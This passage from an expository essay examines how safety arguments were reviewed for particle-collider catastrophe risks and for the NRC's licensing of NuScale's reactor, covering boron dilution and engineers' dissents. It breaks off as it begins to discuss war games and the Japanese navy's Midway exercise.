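Kent also multiplied the ten-year limit of 2 in 100 million by the six billion people then alive, which gives 120 expected deaths. He doubted that any government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. Such multiplication is a standard way to compare a small chance of a huge loss with a larger chance of a small one, though De Rújula told *New Scientist* that Kent's use of it was "absurd". British rules for nuclear waste disposal allowed at most a one-in-a-million risk per year of killing about five people. Kent calculated that a policy consistent with those rules would require the risk of killing everyone to be well below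 $10^{-15}$ per year, or below $10^{-22}$ if future generations count.

These figures are upper limits, and Kent stressed that the true risk may well have been zero. He argued that the cosmic-ray evidence could not show this without the theory.

After Kent's criticism, the panel refined its calculation and improved the limits tenfold, to 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 500,000. It also removed the reassuring descriptions and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, called this a considerable shift of ground. He believed that the US government had authorised RHIC partly based on the first version, and he knew of no attempt to seek authorisation again. In April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the uncorrected report.

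### Survivor bias

The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found another gap in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, they conclude that the Earth's long survival does not show that planet-destroying disasters are rare. Even if most planets like the Earth had been destroyed, everyone able to ask how often this happens would be living on one of the exceptions.

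The remedy is to look at objects whose destruction would have left the observers alive. Mercury, Mars and the other planets have not turned into black holes or strange matter, and many stars are more than ten billion years old. That evidence largely restores the safety argument for strangelets and black holes. It doesn't help with vacuum decay, because the destruction would reach observers at the same moment as the light that showed it coming. Hut and Rees's calculation therefore had the most serious problem, despite its enormous margin.

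Tegmark and Bostrom proposed a repair based on when the Earth formed. If vacuum decay were common, most observers should live on planets that formed early, before it had destroyed much of the universe. The Earth formed rather late, about nine billion years after the Big Bang. From this they calculated, with 99.9% confidence, that natural catastrophes of this kind strike a given place less than once in a billion years on average. Assuming that nature triggers such events at least a thousand times as often as accelerators do, they put the accelerator risk below $10^{-12}$ per year.

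Kent disputed the repair within weeks, in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*. The reasoning works only for catastrophes that can prevent a planet from forming. Vacuum decay arguably can, since it would ruin a region of space whether or not planets had formed there, but an asteroid or a strangelet cannot. The repair may therefore still hold for vacuum decay, the case that needed it most. Kent also objected to the factor of a thousand, because on the Brookhaven panel's most cautious assumptions the natural rate was only ten times the collider's.

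### Black holes, from 1999 to 2008

The Brookhaven panel had dealt with black holes in about a page. It calculated that gravity in a RHIC collision would reach at most $10^{-22}$ of the strength needed to form a black hole. The panel wrote that more powerful accelerators would come closer on a related measure, but that getting anywhere near the danger level was "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future.

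Two years after this assurance, in 2001, two teams of theorists showed that the LHC, then under construction, might make black holes after all. If space has extra dimensions too small to notice, gravity could be much stronger over tiny distances than the panel had assumed. The panel's arithmetic was correct for ordinary gravity, but the panel had not considered that gravity might behave differently.

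CERN then asked for a review, and its LHC Safety Study Group reported in 2003. The group relied on Hawking radiation, a process in which a black hole gives off energy, shrinks and disappears. Most physicists expect this process to occur, but nobody had observed it, and the LHC itself might have provided the first test. According to Johnson's *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a pioneer of the theory raised doubts about it in 2004.

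CERN set up a new five-person LHC Safety Assessment Group in 2007. The group's report appeared in June 2008 and drew heavily on a long technical paper, released at the same time, by Michelangelo Mangano of CERN and Steven Giddings of the University of California, Santa Barbara. Giddings had helped to raise the possibility as a member of one of the 2001 teams, and he now helped to address it, as Teller had with the burning atmosphere.

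In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) based each part of their safety argument on the assumption that the previous part had failed.

They first argued that a black hole made from colliding quarks should be able to decay back into ordinary particles, whether or not Hawking's derivation is right. The decay should take about $10^{-27}$ seconds.

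If black holes were somehow stable, most would carry an electric charge from the quarks that made them. Charged ones made by cosmic rays would stop inside the Earth and the Sun. Both have survived, so these black holes would have to be harmless. LHC black holes would be a special danger only if they lost their charge without decaying, although physicists explain both processes by much the same principles.

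The third part, which takes up most of the paper, assumes that black holes are both stable and neutral. How fast they would grow depends on the distance over which the extra dimensions strengthen gravity. If this is less than about 20 nanometres (billionths of a metre), a black hole inside the Earth would grow too slowly to matter before the solar system ends. If it is more, the Earth might be in danger sooner, and Johnson gives a figure of 300,000 years for a single extra dimension. But then black holes made by cosmic rays would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast, neutral ones. Astronomers see such stars that are more than a billion years old, which rules out any distance above about 1.5 nanometres, including all those that would endanger the Earth.

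Giddings and Mangano chose pessimistic values throughout, assuming the fastest plausible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars. Survivor bias does not affect this part either, because people on Earth could have watched a distant white dwarf disappear.

Ellis and colleagues still used Hawking radiation in their 2008 argument, although Johnson writes that CERN stopped relying on it after 2004. Their conclusion no longer depended on it. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga argued that some danger remained, and Giddings and Mangano answered some but not all of his points before the LHC started.

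Each successive document stated the conclusion more confidently. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever", which left room for an insignificant risk. The assessment group wrote that the black holes presented "no conceivable danger", and CERN's Scientific Policy Committee then said that the group had given "proof" of safety.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A safety report can at best state how likely a disaster is if its own reasoning is correct. Let $X$ be the disaster and $A$ the event that the argument is sound. The disaster can happen in two ways that do not overlap, either with a sound argument or with an unsound one:

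$$P(X) = P(X \text{ and } A) + P(X \text{ and not } A)$$

The chance that two things both happen is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. Applying this to each term gives the formula that Ord and colleagues use:

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

The report gives only $P(X \mid A)$. Bethe in effect set this term to zero when he said "impossible," but he did not address the second half of the formula, the risk that the argument is wrong.

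Suppose that a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, and that a reviewer thinks there is one chance in a thousand that its argument is flawed. Suppose also that if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. Then

$$P(X) = 10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 1.001 \times 10^{-6}$$

The overall risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the stated one in a billion, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is mistaken. When the stated risk is moderate, a mistake could just as easily have made the report too pessimistic as too optimistic. But when the stated risk is one in a billion, the true figure can be only slightly lower, while it could be far higher.

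Nobody knows the chance that a given argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. Johnson also uses a finding that about one in ten statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* was wrong. Most of those errors were in rounding or copying, so the finding is a poor guide to how often a whole argument fails. Neither figure shows how reliably the physicists who reviewed the collider reports detect errors.

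Another approach is to count steps. The supernova argument for RHIC needs about 30. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{30} \approx 0.003$$

or 0.3%. This is more than a million times the annual risk limit of 2 in a billion that the argument produced. It is the chance of an error, though, and many errors would leave the conclusion standing.

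Ord and colleagues divide the possible errors into three kinds. A calculation error is a mistake in the working, like the mix-up between metric and imperial units that led NASA to lose a Mars spacecraft in 1999. In a model error, the theory is adequate but the analyst leaves out something that matters, as at Castle Bravo. A theory error is a flaw in the accepted science. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay was helping to keep it warm.

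The collider reviews contain at least two of these types of error. The model did not account for survivor bias, and the 1999 assurance about black holes depended on a theory of gravity that may be incomplete. The "comfortable margin of error" is harder to classify, because the panel misread the significance of its own result. A reviewer could have missed that mistake even after checking every equation.

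The LHC's own construction included an error that survived repeated checking. In 2007 a magnet unit built for the LHC by the American laboratory Fermilab burst during a test because of a design fault. Neither the original designers nor the reviewers in four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002 had noticed it. Fermilab's director, Pier Oddone, said that his staff were "dumbfounded that we missed some very simple balance of forces". The test exposed this fault, but nobody could run a comparable test for a black hole that might destroy the Earth.

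A second argument helps because the reviewer still has one sound argument if the other fails. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The 2008 paper has more steps than the supernova argument, but its strength is that many of them belong to alternative arguments, so a mistake in one part need not invalidate the others. The alternatives are not fully independent, however, because the same two people wrote them all and the arguments about decay and charge share some physics. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the arguments share a fatal mistake, adding more of the same kind cannot reduce the chance that they all fail below 1 in 10,000.

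The risk from a flawed safety argument depends on $P(X \mid \text{not } A)$, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and that the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overconfident to assume this without further argument, and concluded that the 2008 assessment should not be treated as final. A physicist could answer that a flaw in a safety argument does not create a danger. Jaffe and colleagues made this point about strangelets, noting that discarding the evidence from the Moon does not make RHIC any more likely to produce one. If so, the true figure may be far below 0.15%, but that still has to be argued, and the safety reports did not estimate it.

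Ord and colleagues answer the complaint that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. They reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, and that not dropping it is just as likely to cause some unforeseen catastrophe, so the two risks cancel out. The risks of running and not running the LHC were not symmetrical in this way, because physicists had described a mechanism by which running it might cause a disaster. Reviewers must still decide which mechanisms are plausible enough to count, and if the standard were too low, an imaginative critic could delay almost any experiment.

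The formula also applies to the paper that proposed it. Ord and colleagues accept this, and note that even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong, the one-in-a-billion estimate in their example should still rise to about one in ten million.

### Who the reviewers were

Four of the five people who wrote the 2008 safety report worked in CERN's Theory Division, and the fifth came from the Russian Academy of Sciences. One of the four, Mangano, was reviewing an argument he had helped to write. Giddings did not work for CERN, but he had already arranged a visiting position there. John Ellis, who also co-wrote the report, told *Physics World* in 2010 that there was "no scientific motivation" for the safety reviews and that they were "a foregone conclusion". He added that the public had a right to expect CERN to show that its safety arguments were valid.

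Ellis may have meant only that the cosmic-ray argument had settled the matter, but a reviewer who believes that has little reason to look hard for a flaw. Jos Engelen, CERN's chief scientific officer, told *The New Yorker* in 2007 that CERN officials had instructions to say that the probability of disaster was zero rather than very small.

Independent experts were hard to find. CERN claimed that half the world's particle physicists came there for their research, and many of the rest knew people who did. Even Kent, one of the most persistent critics of the RHIC reports, thanked CERN for financial support. The supernova paper about RHIC also listed CERN's Theory Division as an affiliation for its three physicists. Johnson's *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that CERN might have gained from a delay at RHIC, which would have given the physicists a motive to find a danger. But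 CERN planned similar collisions, and a finding against RHIC would have counted against those too.

Outsiders and critics found several of the problems. Kent corrected the odds, and Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out the survivor bias. But the CERN group of 1999 found the problem of slow products, and Giddings and Mangano built the strongest argument while one worked at CERN and the other was about to visit. People close to the project knew the physics well enough to repair the case, but they seem to have been less reliable at judging how reassuring the result was.

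### What courts did and could do

Opponents of the LHC went to court, but by 2009 jurisdictional obstacles had kept any court from ruling on the safety argument. In 2008 a federal court in Hawaii dismissed *Sancho v. US Department of Energy* for lack of jurisdiction. CERN has legal immunity in both of its host countries, Switzerland and France.

Johnson thinks that a court could have judged such a case without deciding who was right about the physics. In 2009 he proposed that judges ask whether the underlying theory might be defective, whether the scientific work might be faulty, whether the scientists had been credulous or neglectful, and whether bias had influenced them. In 2017 he added that judges should look at the culture and politics of the organisation making the safety claim, and should be warier of complicated arguments because they leave more room for biased choices. By these standards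 he found several reasons to be sceptical of CERN's assessment, though he did not claim that the LHC was dangerous.

He also suggested comparing what experts say about their own experiment with what they say elsewhere. The physicist Lisa Randall was confident that the LHC was safe, but when she wrote about the financial crisis, she warned that experts have conflicts of interest and that even unlikely events deserve attention when the harm could be very large. A judge could ask her why the same warning did not apply to physicists, and could follow her answer without understanding black holes. Randall wrote that she did not quite know how to resolve this tension.

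Most of Johnson's questions are about the proposer, and they would make a judge suspicious of almost any large laboratory, whether or not its experiment was safe. His preference for simple arguments would also have led a judge to favour "The Earth is still here" over the 2008 paper, which is much more complicated, with nine technical appendices, but also much stronger. A judge would do better to ask whether the steps form a single chain or several separate arguments, and what would be left if one of them failed.

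## Licensing new reactor designs: questions, audits and independent calculations

Most of the people who reviewed the collider safety reports worked for the laboratories or had close ties to them. A company that wants to build a nuclear power plant in the United States has to convince a separate agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has its own engineers and computer models and can refuse a license. But the NRC does not design reactors, and its staff initially know far less about a new design than the company that spent years developing it.

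The best-documented recent example is the first design from NuScale Power, an Oregon company. According to the NRC's *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023), it was the first small modular reactor the agency had reviewed. Up to 12 reactor modules, each producing 50 megawatts of electricity, would sit mostly under water in a shared pool. Water would circulate through each core without pumps, and in an emergency the plant would not need diesel generators or pumps to inject water.

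### How a review works

A reactor company and its regulator start talking long before the company applies. In 2012 NuScale sent the NRC a list of where its design departed from the usual ways of meeting the rules. It also submitted topical reports, using each to ask the NRC staff to approve a single method or feature that it could then rely on in the main application.

When the application arrives, the staff decide whether it is complete enough to review. NuScale applied on 31 December 2016, and the NRC announced on 30 March 2017 that it had accepted the application. Acceptance starts the review and does not mean the NRC has judged the design safe.

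The staff then divide the application into chapters and look for gaps. They can send the company a written request for additional information, and its answer becomes part of the formal record. They can also audit the company, reading its internal calculations and questioning its engineers. An audit is quicker and helps reviewers work out what to ask, but the company still has to put on the record anything the staff's decision depends on. The NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) concludes that the staff sometimes sent NuScale written questions when they should have held an audit first.

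For selected results, the staff test the applicant's answer by running a calculation with their own tools, called a confirmatory analysis. This falls between checking the applicant's work and reproducing it, and it can only test the scenarios that somebody thought to run.

The staff write up their findings in a safety evaluation. An early draft lists the open items, an advanced version should have none, and the final version supports the agency's decision. To approve a design, the staff must find "reasonable assurance" that it will adequately protect public health and safety. This standard does not require certainty, and the NRC has not tied it to a particular probability, so two engineers can accept the same calculation and still disagree about whether the design passes.

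### The advisory committee

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a group of up to 15 part-time experts who report directly to the NRC's commissioners, reviews the staff's work. The staff mostly check compliance with the rules chapter by chapter, while the committee looks at how the whole plant would behave. The committee can't veto a design. If it disagrees with the staff, the commissioners decide.

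Congress established the committee in law after a dispute over a reactor in Michigan. In a 1956 internal report, the committee told the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, that a group of utilities had not supplied enough information to show that their sodium-cooled reactor could run safely. The commission gave the utilities a conditional construction permit anyway. In 1957 Congress passed a law requiring the committee to review every power reactor application and publish its reports.

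*Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve, 2026) credits the committee with several early improvements. In 1959 it refused to endorse a reactor at Piqua, Ohio, without a stronger containment system, and the applicant agreed to add one. In 1964 its concern that a control rod might shoot out of the core led to design changes in large reactors. More recently, the committee reported that the NRC had fully adopted or would fully adopt about 85% of the committee's recommendations from fiscal year 2023.

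They also calculate that the committee's reviews took only about 3 to 11% of the total time for new reactor licences and permits. This figure mostly covers the months between the staff's advanced evaluation and the committee's report, and omits the hours staff and applicants spent preparing for meetings, which are not publicly recorded. Meserve used to chair the NRC, so he may be inclined to think well of its procedures, but the dates used in the calculation are public.

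### NuScale's 42 months

The NRC finished its safety evaluation of NuScale's design in August 2020, within the planned 42 months, even though the company had applied before its design was complete. NuScale had not finished designing the piping and had not begun some of the piping analyses. It also lacked test results for a new valve meant to stop the emergency cooling system from starting by accident. The results arrived during the review and led to numerous design changes, and the staff had to revisit work they had already covered.

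The staff proposed that NuScale answer each written question within 30 days, but the company asked for 60. It met the 60-day limit about 70% of the time for the main application and 80% for its topical reports. Many of the late answers concerned the 29 issues that the staff had listed as "highly challenging".

The NRC caused some of the delay itself by spreading the work across many specialist branches. Reviewers did not always know how much their part mattered to the safety of the whole plant, so they sometimes put more effort into a topic than its risk justified.

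The reviewers also missed a change in the application itself. Water inside a steam generator's tubes can surge back and forth, and strong surges might damage the tubes and break the devices that control the flow. In the second revision of its application, NuScale stated that these devices ruled out such surges. In the third, it stated that the devices reduced the surges to acceptable limits, and in a later one, only that they reduced the potential for surges. The staff's evaluation relied on the earlier, stronger statements, and the staff noticed the gap only after issuing the advanced version of the evaluation, which was meant to have no open items. NuScale had tested the devices only with water flowing steadily forwards.

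The NRC left the steam generator issue out of its approval, along with part of the radiation shielding and a possible leak from a gas monitoring system. Anyone who wants to build the plant must resolve all three first. Postponing these questions helped the NRC finish on schedule.

### How boron could restart the reactor

The most serious problem concerned boron, which absorbs neutrons. Operators dissolve it in a reactor's cooling water to help control the chain reaction. When the water boils, nearly all the boron stays behind, as salt does when seawater boils.

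NuScale's emergency cooling system depends on boiling. Valves open and let steam out of the reactor vessel into a steel container around it. The steam condenses on the container's cold wall, and the water runs back into the vessel and reaches the core through the downcomer, the ring-shaped space around it. Boiling leaves boron behind, so boron builds up in the core while the water in the downcomer becomes steadily more dilute.

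The core is safe as long as the diluted water enters it slowly and mixes with the water already there. If something suddenly pushed a large amount in, the chain reaction could restart and might damage the fuel. The ACRS's *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale Small Modular Reactor* (2020) estimates that in some accidents the downcomer water would become dilute enough within a few hours to cause this.

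NuScale answered the staff's main written question about boron in September 2018, then replaced that answer in July 2019 and again in November 2019. The answer showed that the water in the downcomer would lose almost all its boron. The staff nevertheless issued an advanced safety evaluation with no open items in February 2020.

That same month, committee members pointed out the danger of the diluted water in the downcomer. On 27 February, in the thirty-fifth month of the review, NuScale wrote a condition report, an internal record of a mistake. One cause of the mistake, according to the NRC's *Supervisor's evaluation*, was that the company had not properly followed up its own study of which physical effects mattered in the design.

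In May NuScale changed the conditions that open the emergency valves. It also added holes to the riser, the tall chimney above the core, so that water containing boron could flow into the downcomer and mix. This helped until the valves opened, but then the water level would fall below the holes and the water in the downcomer would become dilute again.

On 1 June, the committee told the NRC in a letter, the ACRS's *NuScale Areas of Focus* (2020), that it could not reach a final conclusion on the design's safety until NuScale had resolved the boron problem. In the NRC's *NuScale Area of Focus* (2020), the staff answered this point with a single sentence acknowledging the committee's viewpoint. Two days after its letter, the committee asked what would happen when operators tried to bring the reactor back to normal by adding water.

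### The engineer who would not sign

Shanlai Lu, a senior NRC engineer who had worked on the safety evaluation, tried to answer that question with several colleagues. In July he formally refused to support the chapters on accidents and emergency cooling.

Lu (2020), in *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation Boron Dilution Events*, argued that the new holes did not solve the problem. In one of his scenarios, operators spray cold water into the top of the reactor vessel. The pressure drops, and within a minute diluted water replaces all the water in the core. Lu's preliminary estimate was that this would raise reactivity, which engineers measure in dollars, by 21 dollars. Above one dollar, the chain reaction can grow too fast for anyone to control.

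He also estimated how often such an accident might damage a core. He started with a chance of at least 1 in 1,000 per year that the emergency valves would open. For about a third of each fuel cycle, the water would contain enough boron for its loss to matter. He put the chance that operators would then wrongly add water at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Multiplying these figures gives

$$10^{-3} \times 0.33 \times 10^{-3} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{-7}$$

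at the low end and

$$10^{-3} \times 0.33 \times 10^{-2} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{-6}$$

at the high end, or between about one in three million and one in 300,000 per year. Lu's own upper figure was ten times higher than this calculation gives. He had described the 1 in 1,000 chance of the valves opening as a minimum, which might explain the difference, but he did not show the calculation.

Lu thought the reactor might restart even if operators did nothing. NuScale had assumed that the water in the core and the water just above it would mix completely. When Lu assumed slightly less mixing, the reaction restarted after about 20 hours with every control rod in place, or after nine hours with one rod stuck. He suggested adding a passive system to supply extra boron, which he believed NuScale could do without delaying the review.

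In a point-by-point reply, his supervisor wrote that experiments showed boiling water mixes well, and that in NuScale's calculations the reactor stayed shut down even under a more pessimistic assumption. To add water, operators would have to override automatic safeguards in several deliberate steps. The NRC treats that as operator error and considers it in a separate assessment of unlikely accidents. A separate NRC research office had looked at these cases and agreed that one way of adding water might set off a dangerous surge, but only after several unlikely failures. The supervisor also wrote that it was not the NRC's role to require a particular design change when a company could meet the rules in other ways.

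The staff's confirmatory analysis did find a problem with a related claim. NuScale had concluded that a small leak could not uncover the new holes before the emergency valves opened. The staff found one case in which it could, with an unusually cold pool, a small break in a particular pipe and valves at the worst end of their tolerance. They judged this combination so unlikely that they dropped the usual assumption that one control rod would stick. Without that assumption the reactor stayed shut down, and they accepted the design.

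The NRC's *Implementation Guidance for NCP* (non-concurrence process) sets out how the agency handles objections like Lu's. An employee writes down the objection before the agency issues the document, and the supervisor comments on it. A senior manager, normally the one who will sign the disputed document, must consider both and give reasons for the decision. In Lu's case that manager was Joseph Donoghue, who wrote that Lu had raised "valid technical concerns" but that the staff's work was thorough enough. He rejected the objection on 13 August, two weeks before the NRC issued the final safety evaluation. The form records that Lu "continued to non-concur". The procedure put a detailed criticism on the public record, but nobody independent made the decision.

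### Approval with the question still open

Lu had also presented his concerns to the advisory committee on 8 July. On 29 July the committee recommended approval, finding reasonable assurance that the plant could operate without undue risk to the public. In the same letter it warned that operators would be unable to measure where the boron was during these accidents. It asked to review a recovery plan, further valve tests and an updated risk assessment later. The committee was not unanimous on the steam generators, and some members thought NuScale should have finished that work before getting any approval.

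Within two months the committee had gone from saying it could reach no conclusion to recommending approval, although it still considered the boron problem unresolved. The problem could still be addressed later, because approving a standard design does not allow anyone to build or run a plant, the most important operating procedures did not exist yet, and the NRC would have to review any reactor again before it started up. But a later reviewer may find it harder to demand a major change once the agency has approved the basic design.

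The disagreement continued after the approval. In October, committee member March-Leuba (2020) wrote in *Boron Dilution Events in the NuScale Power Module* that, to his knowledge, neither NuScale nor the staff had evaluated most of the scenarios that worried him. He pointed out that recovering the reactor would usually require raising the water level, which could sweep diluted water into the core even if the operators made no mistake. He thought the analysis could wait until the rest of the plant had been designed, but should be done before the NRC licensed a plant. In November, the ACRS (2020) told the NRC that it disagreed with the staff's response to three of its conclusions and recommendations on boron.

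NuScale returned in 2022 with a second version that raised the output of each module from 50 to 77 megawatts. It later gave the NRC analyses of a design that included pipes to improve mixing and a basket of boron to dissolve into the water, which resembles the passive system Lu had suggested. Bowen and colleagues note that the committee concluded the changes dealt with its concerns about boron. The changes do not prove that Lu was right about the first version, since a more powerful reactor may need extra protection anyway. Nobody has built the 50-megawatt design, so there is no operating experience to settle the argument.

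NuScale missed the boron problem for years, and the staff nearly missed it too. Much of the evidence was already in the company's answers, but the committee caught the problem, probably because its members were asking how the whole system would behave. We cannot tell from one case how often this happens, or how many problems all three groups missed.

### A dissent about earthquakes

John Ma, a senior structural engineer at the NRC, raised a different objection shortly after the agency approved the design in September 2020. He argued that NuScale had not shown that the reactor building would survive the largest earthquake considered in its design. A collapse could release radioactive material and kill people. He wanted the building to meet at least the standards engineers use to keep ordinary buildings from collapsing.

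Ma filed a differing professional opinion, a procedure that lets staff challenge a decision the agency has already made. A panel and NRC managers dismissed his case in April 2021. Andrea Veil, who ran the office that had approved the design, replied that NRC policy did not require "100 percent certainty" that the building would stay up, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC Must Act to Ensure the NuScale Reactor Building Will Not* (2022). She was applying the standard of reasonable assurance rather than the proof Ma had asked for.

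He appealed, and in February 2022 the agency's top staff official partly agreed with him. NuScale had averaged the stresses over parts of the structure, which makes local peaks look smaller, and the staff had not properly documented why they accepted this. Ma (2022), in *Respond and Request to EDO*, welcomed the order to look again. But the review went back to Veil's office, which reported that its original evaluation was acceptable and that the approval needed no changes. Gardner (2022), in *U.S. Nuclear Power Regulator Backs NuScale Design After Quake Safety Review*, reported that Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group often critical of the nuclear industry, wanted a panel from outside the NRC to decide.

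The staff may have been right about the building, but Ma's appeal had exposed a gap in their reasoning, and the same staff then judged whether the gap mattered.

### Shorter reviews since 2025

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC, through Executive Order 14300, to set an 18-month limit for final decisions on applications to build and operate new reactors. He also directed the advisory committee to concentrate on issues that are truly novel or noteworthy. Later that month the NRC approved NuScale's second design after just under two years. The first had taken more than three and a half years, according to Utility Dive. Camacho (2025), in *NuScale secures NRC approval for second small reactor design*, described the second review as finished in record time and noted the pressure from the White House. But the staff had begun that review long before the order, and they already knew much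 of the design.

The NRC then issued several construction permits in 2026. The first for an advanced reactor that year went to TerraPower's sodium-cooled plant at Kemmerer, Wyoming. The permit for a small water-cooled reactor at Clinch River, Tennessee, took 14 months. In November the NRC issued one for X-energy's gas-cooled Xe-100 reactors at Seadrift, Texas.

The NRC's 14-month review settled less than its 42-month review of NuScale. The NuScale review certified a design, which settles most safety questions for every company that later uses it. The shorter review was for a construction permit, which allows one company to start building at one site, based on a preliminary design. The company needs a separate operating licence to run the reactor. The ACRS (2026) wrote in March that permit applications may lack the analysis needed to make a strong safety case, so much of the technical work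 shifts to the operating licence. The committee expects that second review to use more resources and perhaps take longer. The total time won't be known until these plants have been through both reviews.

Part of the saving comes from repetition. Kairos Power applied for two construction permits for the same type of reactor. Bowen and colleagues found that the staff finished the first safety evaluation in 18.4 months and the second in 10.2. Applicants can lengthen a review by changing reactor types. In Virginia, the utility Dominion applied to build one type in 2007, switched to another in 2010 and switched back in 2013.

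### The arguments over speed

Needlessly delaying a sound reactor is also a false rejection, and supporters of faster reviews can point to real waste. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) credits better management, parallel reviews and changes in the advisory committee's involvement with cutting up to eight months from construction permit schedules. The alliance argues that the NRC can go further under existing law without compromising safety. NuScale complained that the NRC's demands had grown from one applicant to the next without anyone asking whether they made reactors safer. The company had an interest in saying so, but the NRC's own account of misplaced effort gives the complaint some support.

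The advisory committee has changed its methods too. It now starts work soon after the NRC accepts an application, without waiting for the staff's evaluation, and it no longer reviews every chapter. It says it has finished its recent reviews on time or early. These changes should save time without necessarily weakening the review, since the committee found the boron problem by looking at the whole system.

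Critics worry more about pressure on the reviewers' judgement. Bowen and colleagues want to protect the committee partly because, they write, the Trump administration has broadly challenged the NRC's independence. They would still let the committee skip designs that the NRC has already approved. The committee itself reported that some applicants were changing or deleting basic design criteria without enough technical justification. It warned that this could make accidents more likely, particularly for new designs with little operating experience. A short review gives a company less time to fix such an application.

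An 18-month deadline starting in March 2017 would have required the NRC to decide on NuScale's application by September 2018. NuScale gave its first answer to the staff's main question about boron that month, and the committee did not recognise the danger until 17 months later. A deadline might have led the company to finish its tests before applying, and the reviewers might have turned to the hardest issues sooner, but the reviewers would still have had to find the problem in about half the time. The NRC could also have refused the application at the deadline, but an agency under pressure to approve reactors may be reluctant to do that.

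In 2025 the Department of Energy started a pilot programme that lets some developers begin without an NRC licence. The department itself authorises their test reactors, which are outside its national laboratories. A working test reactor could provide evidence that no calculation can, especially about new fuels and coolants. But the department also promotes nuclear power, so it has a stake in the outcome. The executive order tells the NRC to create a faster route for designs that the department has tested successfully, and to avoid revisiting risks already addressed. If the NRC relies on the department's conclusions without checking them, its approval will add little evidence to the department's.

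Companies and laboratories have also begun using AI to prepare applications. In July 2025 Microsoft and Idaho National Laboratory announced a tool that drafts the engineering and safety reports needed for a nuclear licence, for people to check. Faster drafting would not have helped NuScale much, because its worst delays came from missing tests and late design changes. Similar software might help reviewers more. A program that compared each revision of the application with the staff's evaluation could have flagged that NuScale no longer claimed to have ruled out surges in the steam generators. An engineer would still have had to decide whether the change was dangerous.

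## War games as a test of military plans

A military plan has to survive an enemy who looks for its weak points and changes course to exploit them. The NRC's reviewers did not face this problem when they worked out how water and boron would behave in a reactor. A calculation can account for the enemy's response only if somebody has already guessed what it will be. In a war game, the reviewers put a person in command of the enemy's forces and ask them to make the plan fail.

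Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, uses the analyst Peter Perla's definition of a war game as a model of warfare without real forces, in which players on opposing sides make decisions that shape events and then have to respond to what happens. This definition excludes computer simulations that run without players. It also excludes meetings to discuss a plan, which gamers call BOGSATs, for "bunch of guys sitting around a table".

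### How a game works

The organisers first write a scenario, which sets out where the war starts, what forces each side has and what each side wants. They usually call their own side Blue and the enemy Red. Organisers often simplify the politics so that the fighting can begin, which can distort the result. In a large game at the US Naval War College in 2000, a few experts played the national leadership. Under pressure from the game's directors, they made quick, aggressive decisions, which let Blue strike first and win a crushing victory. The college concluded that fast, networked command was very beneficial. Rubel, who later ran its wargaming department, thinks the leadership's role was too unrealistic to support that conclusion.

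The players are supposed to try to win, but they take more risks than real commanders because nobody dies and nothing happens after the last move. In Cold War games, Blue players often lost their amphibious ships by leaving them in exposed positions. Red players may lose interest and stop looking for flaws in Blue's plan if the organisers keep forbidding them reasonable moves.

Someone then has to decide what each move achieved. Rubel calls a game rigidly assessed if written rules and tables determine this, often with dice. In a freely assessed game, umpires decide, sometimes by starting from the situation the sponsors need next and working backwards to what must have happened. Rubel thinks such games can reveal defects in a plan but cannot show who would win.

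Fixed rules have a different weakness. In one teaching game at the college, a small Red force scored a hit only by rolling a one or a two on a ten-sided die. It did so five times in a row and hammered a larger Blue fleet. The chance of five such rolls is

$$0.2^5 = 0.00032$$

or about 3 in 10,000. A frustrated Blue player complained that it was "a dice game, not a capabilities game". Over a thousand plays the fluke would hardly matter, but organisers run most war games only once.

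After a game, analysts have to trace each result back to a player's decision, a rule or an umpire's ruling. This is harder than recording what people said about the game. Rubel describes a military organisation that pooled the findings of many games and gave more weight to those that came up most often. But its system mainly collected the comments of senior experts, and the same experts attended one game after another. One opinion could therefore look like several independent findings, as in Goldman's problem of experts who copy each other.

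### Midway

The best-known story about a corrupted war game comes from the Japanese navy in 1942. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto wanted to attack Midway, an American atoll in the Pacific, to draw out the US aircraft carriers and destroy them. His officers played through the plan aboard the battleship *Yamato* at the start of May, a month before the battle. The chief umpire was Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, Yamamoto's own chief of staff.

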